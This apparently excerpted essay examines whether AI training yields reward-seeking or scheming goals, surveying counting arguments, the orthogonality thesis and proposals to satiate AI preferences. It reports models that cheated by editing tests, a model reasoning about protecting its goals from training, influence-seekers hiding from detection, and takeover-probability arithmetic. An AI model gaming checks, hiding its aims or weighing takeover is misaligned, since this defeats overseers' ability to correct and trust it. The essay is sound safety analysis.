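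Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding problems. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests meant to check their work. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The fake documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned a broader habit of pleasing the grader.

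These are the best measurements so far of whether training produces reward-seeking, but the evidence that it grows over time comes from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous, because the model might not seek reward or the documents might not have changed its beliefs properly. Someone who trusts the toy model could suggest that Olmo's training wasn't varied enough, but that explanation is unsupported until someone measures the variety and shows that it matters.

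The o3 results also don't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. The test would give the same result for a model that pleased its grader as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from changing its goals. That kind of planning requires a model to think about the effects of its own training. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally does this unprompted. In their examples, it seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended.

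### Reward for one task or reward without limit

An AI that wants reward for its own sake may or may not have an open-ended goal. One commenter on the toy model imagines an AI that earns reward based on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might wipe out humanity, fortify its computers and set its reward to infinity, or it might suggest exercise routines and cheer the user on. The essay's reply is that a reward-seeker could behave in the second way. How dangerous it is depends on how much reward it wants and over what period.

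Suppose an AI cares only about its score on the current task, which ranges from 0 to 1. If it expects 0.95 from honest work, complete control of the world could add at most 0.05. If a failed takeover would leave it with 0, an attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 95% chance of success. Capped goals like this one become more dangerous when the agent expects to do badly at its task. An AI that expected only 0.1 from honest work would prefer a takeover with an 11% chance of success, if it had no easier way to cheat and could finish before its work was graded.

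By contrast, an AI that wanted as much total reward as possible, for as long as possible, would have the same reason as a paperclip maximizer to keep taking resources.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers which of these motives training is likely to produce. It defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. An AI whose episode is one short task has almost no time to take over the world before the reward arrives, but one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode may have plenty. Developers can't rule this out just by keeping training tasks short, because a deployed AI might form its own idea of how long an episode lasts.

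An AI might also care about even less than an episode. Training often reinforces an action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and a three-step task gives a reward of 1 after the first step and 1 after the third, the first step has a return of 2, but the third has a return of only 1 because the first reward has already been received. An AI that cared only about the return on its current action would find it hard to take over, since one action is rarely enough and its later actions would be chosen for a different aim. When the only reward comes at the end, as is usual for language models, every step has the same return if γ is 1, so an AI that cared only about that return would be just as useful as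 one that cared about the whole episode.

Redwood Research calls AIs that want reward, or something close to it, "fitness-seekers". The most worrying kind, the influence-seeker, wants to remain in the models that developers deploy and will give up reward now to do so. Developers could detect an ordinary reward-seeker by offering it genuine control over its own training on an isolated computer. If it believed the offer, it would set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew that the developers would then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker would also expect that refusal, so it would leave its reward alone. Developers who keep training against the reward-seekers they catch might therefore end up with an AI that is harder to catch and has longer-term aims.

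A paperclip maximizer could also pass such a test. But to score well throughout training, it would have to keep working out that a high score now leads to more paperclips later. Redwood Research suggests that training may remove this extra reasoning, since the reasoning never changes what the AI does in training, and leave a plain desire for reward. Training can't directly distinguish motives that lead to the same behaviour, and both this argument and Ngo's rely on that. Ngo expects the hidden goal to shrink into a squiggle, while Redwood Research thinks the AI might lose that goal and keep the habit of scoring well. Nobody has tested which is more likely in a very capable AI.

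### Giving an AI the reward it wants

If an AI mainly wants high scores, developers could give it high scores. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes doing this as long as developers don't catch the AI undermining their control, and adding a small bonus for good work so that the AI keeps trying. The essay compares such wants to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger does no harm when they can easily buy food.

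How much developers must give up to satisfy a model's goal depends on the details of the goal. If the goal is for the grader to record a perfect score, they give up almost nothing. If the goal is for the score to change the model's internal settings, developers could still satisfy it by making the change in a copy that nobody uses. But if the goal is for those changes to affect the model that does a company's most important work, satisfying it means handing over influence.

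The proposal is to find a payment that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of the best cheap outcome. An AI with no other unintended wants should then attempt a takeover only if

chance of success > 0.99 × confidence that the developers will pay

An AI that is 90% confident that developers will pay needs about an 89% chance of success, while one that is only 50% confident needs a chance of just under 50%. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep their promises, including those they make during experiments. The method would still fail with an AI so powerful that it was almost certain to win.

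Satisfying an AI's modest wants could also backfire if the AI had a more ambitious goal. Suppose easily satisfied wants account for 90% of its unintended motivation and a desire for long-term power accounts for the other 10%. Once developers satisfy the easy wants, the desire for power is most of the unintended motivation that remains. The AI would still have a reason to avoid getting caught, since it would lose what developers give it, but it might have been safer when it was chasing scores.

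Finding out what an AI wants may be the hardest part. The essay describes two trials of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, both after explaining the purpose to the model. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. It refused to choose in one trial, and in the other it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for completing the task. An AI with no hidden wants might well answer this way, but so might one that hid its wants because it expected its developers to disapprove of them.

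## Do the limits remove more dangerous goals or more safe ones?

Developers can't yet read an AI's goals from its code or trust its descriptions of them, so any forecast of those goals has to be probabilistic. Limiting the possible goals doesn't necessarily improve the odds of a safe one, because a limit might exclude safe goals as well as dangerous ones.

Suppose someone spreads 100 units of probability over the goals a future AI might have, with 20 on dangerous goals and 80 on safe ones, and then learns that some of these goals are impossible. The table shows how the probability of a dangerous goal changes if the remaining goals keep their relative probabilities.

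| What the limit removes | Dangerous units left | Safe units left | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 50 safe units | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 15 dangerous units | 5 | 80 | About 6% |
| Half of each | 10 | 40 | 20% |

A limit lowers the dangerous share of possible goals only if it removes a larger fraction of the dangerous goals than of the safe ones. If there are 100 units of possible goals, removing 50 safe units shrinks the range far more than removing 15 dangerous units, but it doubles the dangerous share.

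This arithmetic applies to developers who keep trying until they get a capable AI. If half of their attempts now fail, they will end up with a dangerous AI 40% of the time. If they gave up after one failure, the chance would stay at 20%. The risk also wouldn't rise if they responded to the limit by choosing another safe goal instead of trying again at random.

The exceptions that Bostrom and Armstrong concede are goals that an AI was very unlikely to have anyway, so ruling them out barely changes the odds of a dangerous goal. Limits on which goals a powerful AI can learn, keep and translate into new concepts could change those odds, but these limits are more speculative.

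### Limits that might exclude human values

Bostrom remarks that it would be easier to build an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculates digits of pi forever, than one with human-like values. A common reason for thinking so is that human values have many parts, and leaving one out could ruin the result. An AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might have everyone repeat the same pleasant afternoon forever. If human values had 100 parts, and developers had an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, they would have only about a 37% chance of getting them all right.

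Memory isn't the obstacle, since a capable AI would have plenty of room for human values. The difficulty is in specifying or teaching them.

Christiano's idea is that only some tractable goals are stable in powerful AI systems with limited computing power. According to Yudkowsky, who isn't certain he is quoting him correctly, Christiano thinks the stable goals might exclude human-friendly ones, although this isn't his leading hypothesis. One possible reason is that such a system could properly supervise its own retraining only if its goal were a direct function of its sense data. An agent that wants a high sensor reading can compare the readings before and after it retrains part of itself, but one that wants people to live well has to rely on its own judgement of what that means, which may be one of the parts it is retraining.

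Yudkowsky calls this possibility bad news for people. But if the conjecture excludes friendly goals because they aren't about sense data, it would also exclude maximizing paperclips, the standard example of a dangerous goal. Goals such as a high reward signal would remain, and an agent with that goal could still want power to protect its signal.

The effect on risk would depend on how the probability was initially divided among goals. Suppose that 70 of the 80 safe units and 10 of the 20 dangerous ones were on goals about the outside world. If the conjecture ruled out all of those goals, 10 units of each kind would remain, and the dangerous share would rise from 20% to 50%. If 19 of the dangerous units were on those goals instead of 10, the dangerous share would fall to about 9%. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth, or whether the conjecture is correct.

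Taylor is more pessimistic about human values. She thinks it is impossible to align a superintelligence with the values people already have, because it would have to translate them into its own concepts and the translation would differ from the original. She also doubts that the brain contains a separate set of values to translate. Reading and arguing about ethics can change how people act as well as what they say they value. She therefore advises people to concentrate on modest near-term increases in intelligence, and not to expect their preferences to survive many changes of concepts.

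Wei Dai replied that the lack of a satisfying translation method so far is very weak evidence that none exists. That seems right, since few people have worked on the problem. Taylor's argument also applies to dangerous goals stated in human concepts. Still, a bad translation does more damage to a friendly goal. A paperclip maximizer that pursues staples instead is as dangerous as before, but an AI that pursues smiling faces instead of happy people is no longer safe.

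But an AI can be safe without having human values. It could have a small task and a strong aversion to side effects, or it could do what its users ask. Some of these goals tolerate mistakes well. If developers want an AI to stop after an hour and it stops after 61 minutes, nobody is worse off. So even if Taylor is right, the damage depends on how many of the 80 safe units were on human values.

### Pointing to a concept the AI already has

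Human values may also be easier to specify than their complexity suggests. A language model has to learn a good deal about honesty, kindness and consent to predict what people write. If developers can get the model to aim at the concepts it has already learned, they don't need to define them from scratch.

A goal's odds could depend heavily on whether the mind already has the concepts involved. Suppose that each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability. A goal that takes 10 more bits than another is then about 1,000 times less likely, and one that takes a million more has practically no chance. But a mind that already has the concepts of "paperclip" and "human welfare" needs only a short pointer to either, so the million-bit disadvantage could shrink to almost nothing.

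Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, makes a similar point about schemers, AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Once a model understands the world and its own situation well enough to scheme, it also has the concepts to represent the goal its developers intended. Humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness for most of history, so evolution could hardly have made them want it directly. Carlsmith thinks a schemer's goal may be slightly simpler than an honest model's, but he doubts that the difference matters much.

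However, pointers shorten the description of every goal the model has a concept for, including dangerous ones such as maximizing paperclips. A pointer can also pick out a concept close to the intended one. "Honest", "honest-sounding" and "honest enough for the grader" may all be about equally easy to point to, and the experiments with o3 suggest that training can push a model towards the last of these.

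Following instructions may be another goal that is simple for a language model. Zack Davis, a commenter on the debate about AI goals, notes that assistants taught to follow instructions using English data can also follow instructions in other languages. This suggests that they learned something more general than a list of requests and responses. An instruction-following AI is only as safe as its instructions, and someone could tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. But unlike a paperclip maximizer, it would have a reason to obey an instruction to stop.

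### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, so it doesn't supply the 20 and the 80 in the table. The critic who in 2022 accused its defenders of sliding from "possible" to "likely" said that, when challenged, they fall back on the modest claim that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. At other times, according to the critic, they write as though an AI's intelligence gave no information about its goals, so that building one would be like drawing a goal at random from a vast range in which nearly every goal is fatal. The critic thought a substantial chance of unfriendly AI was plausible, but said that this claim needs its own evidence.

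The name "orthogonality thesis" may encourage the confusion, since some people use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll, 14 of 16 people told the critic that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the critic ran a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 people chose answers about what is possible in theory. The polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, and an early comment may have influenced the second one.

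The large number of possible minds also doesn't show whether people are more likely to build a dangerous one or a safe one. Yudkowsky argues that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, the claim that some mind has a certain property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. That gives us equally good reason to expect that some possible mind wants paperclips and that some possible mind wants to protect people.

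Bostrom describes some ways to predict an AI's goals without treating them as random. If designers can give an AI the goals they choose, knowing who the designers are and what they want is a good guide to its goals. An AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although the copying process or later upgrades could corrupt them. The 2022 critic added that almost all developers want an AI that people can live with, and that this preference might outweigh even great technical difficulty.

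However, Bostrom's remark that simple goals are easier to build is a claim about likelihood, and it isn't reassuring. It has to rest on facts about how people build AI, because the orthogonality thesis doesn't support it.

### Counting goals

Some people estimate the odds by counting the goals that would fit training, without knowing much about training itself. Carlsmith sets out a strict version of this argument. An honest model needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any ambitious long-term goal, because it will try to score well whatever that goal is. On this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because more goals lead to scheming than to honesty. Carlsmith himself prefers a less precise version, in which the large number of goals that lead to scheming is only a reason to take the possibility seriously, unless there is some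 reason to think training avoids it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A researcher trains a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, showing it the answers to only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. About 10^430,096,561 different functions get all 992 right, and almost all of them give nonsense for the other pairs. Someone who reasoned by counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new pairs, but networks trained on this problem do learn to add them.

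Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything else. Bad solutions of this kind lay close to the good one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right.

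Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should treat all outcomes as equally likely. They reject it because its answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Dividing them into scheming and not scheming might suggest a 50% chance of scheming, but listing a thousand scheming goals and one honest goal gives 99.9%. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less.

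*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this problem with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a line is drawn across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? If you choose both ends of the line at random on the edge, the answer is one third. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is one half. If you choose the midpoint of the line at random from the whole disc, the answer is one quarter. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose the line, and the same is true of choosing a goal at random.

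A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method of choosing goals, unless somebody built a lot of specific information into the method. The reply was that most DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, yet clever animals with legs are common because evolution favoured legs. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares arguments from rarity to the creationist claim that useful proteins are too rare among the possible ones to have evolved. Training is also a selection process, but developers don't yet know how to make it select for safety as reliably as evolution selected for legs, so the comparison gives no reason to put the risk as low as 0.1%.

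Several people defended a weaker form of the argument in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Matthew Barnett agreed that the strict version is very weak, but thought the hazy version is still some evidence. He thought developers were more likely to produce schemers by accidentally rewarding them.

Carlsmith replied with the example of Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, you should think there is a good chance he ate Chinese food. You then learn that he recently played golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled you about his hobbies, but you still know little about what he likes to eat. Similarly, Carlsmith argues, the fact that networks learn to add doesn't settle whether they learn to scheme.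 It would help to know why they learn to add, and whether the same reason favours honesty.

### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thinks Belrose and Pope's parody is mistaken because it counts functions rather than programs. Many different programs can compute the same function, and more programs compute simple functions than complex ones.

Suppose that every program is 100 bits long. If a program needs 20 bits to state the rule for addition, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs follow the rule. If a program needs 60 bits to memorize the training answers, only 40 bits are free, including any that specify its nonsensical answers to new sums, so 2^40 programs memorize. About a trillion times as many programs follow the rule as memorize the answers. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that a network will learn to add.

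Steven Byrnes applied this reasoning to goals in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. A program that specifies "the goal is helpfulness" needs some bits for the word "helpfulness". A program that specifies only "the goal is" and takes its goal from whatever stray bits come next is shorter. If it takes 30 bits to name a goal, then for each program with the goal of helpfulness, about a billion have some other goal. Unlike the program that memorizes sums, these programs don't have to store the right answers. If they are clever enough to scheme, they can work out what the developers want and do it.

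This reply defends the counting argument against the parody, but only if that last condition holds. Byrnes accepts that if AIs aren't able to scheme, counting gives negligible evidence of doom. Hubinger admits that nobody understands the possible settings of a neural network well enough to count them properly. The factor of a billion is only an illustration, because a network's settings are not a string of code with unused space at the end.

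The example does show why it matters when a model learns to scheme. Thirty tests are enough to overcome a factor of a billion if half of the remaining wrong goals fail each one, and training could easily provide that many. But a schemer passes every test that it recognizes, whatever its goal, so after a model has learned to scheme, even a million tests might not help.

Carlsmith therefore sees promise in correcting a model's goals before it understands that it is in training. Suppose a model has learned to want gold coins for all time, when its developers want it to care only about the current task. The developers can offer it a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and train it not to accept. A model that understood the situation might refuse the offer just to protect its goal. Carlsmith warns that developers may not think of all the bad goals they need to test for, and that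 a model trained on a lot of text may be close to understanding its situation from the start.

### Which goals does training lean towards?

If training favours some goals over others, which goals it favours matters more than the size of each group. Belrose and Pope think training is biased against scheming. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith replies that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after it rebels, so in one sense nothing has changed.

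Limited computing power gives another reason for training to favour honesty. A schemer, unlike an honest model, has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, and repeatedly work out why good behaviour serves its hidden goal. Carlsmith thinks this extra work disfavours scheming more than the simplicity of a schemer's goal favours it. In this case, a computational limit does disfavour a dangerous goal more than a safe one. But he isn't sure that either effect is large, and Byrnes suspects that the extra work of deception may be tiny. This work probably matters most early in training, when a model has little computing power to spare.

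Training also works by making small changes to a model, so the easiest goals to reach may be those closest to its current ones. Carlsmith imagines that developers want a model to collect gold coins, but it has learned to collect any round gold thing. Correcting it may take only a small adjustment. But dangerous goals are so varied that one of them might be closer than the intended goal. Carlsmith compares this to a house with 10 Mexican restaurants and 100 Chinese ones within ten miles. If the restaurants are scattered at random, there is a 91% chance that the nearest one is Chinese.

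But if all the Chinese restaurants are on the same street, and that street is no more likely to be nearby than any one of the Mexican restaurants, the chance falls to about 9%. Carlsmith notes that scheming goals might cluster in this way, because a model that cares only about its current task would have to start caring about the distant future before it could have any of them. That may be a large change. He doubts, for example, that any tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him care about the next trillion years. A model that relies on a tangle of habits might be equally hard to convert, because it has no separate goal that training could replace.

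Davis agrees that AI could be extremely dangerous but rejects one common explanation of why. The If Anyone Builds It website states that an AI may not want what its developers trained it to want "because there are many ways to perform well in training". Davis objects that most of those ways are far too complicated for training to find. He mentions a video-game agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games was enough to fix this. The agent then learned to go to the coin, even though some bizarre rule could also have matched all the examples.

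Someone from MIRI replied that a bias towards simple functions doesn't make the result safe, since the simplest function that fits the data may not be the one the developers had in mind. Image classifiers, for example, often rely on patterns that people can't see but that do help predict the right label, so a picture can fool a classifier while looking normal to a person. Davis accepts that the simplest function might be misaligned, but thinks people who expect this should argue for it directly instead of pointing to the number of alternatives.

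He finds current language models fairly reassuring because most of their training data is human writing, which people can inspect. He expects to be less reassured as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and on data that other AIs produce too quickly for anyone to check. A model could then learn the wrong goal from a mistake in the rewards, and a bias towards simple functions would not correct it.
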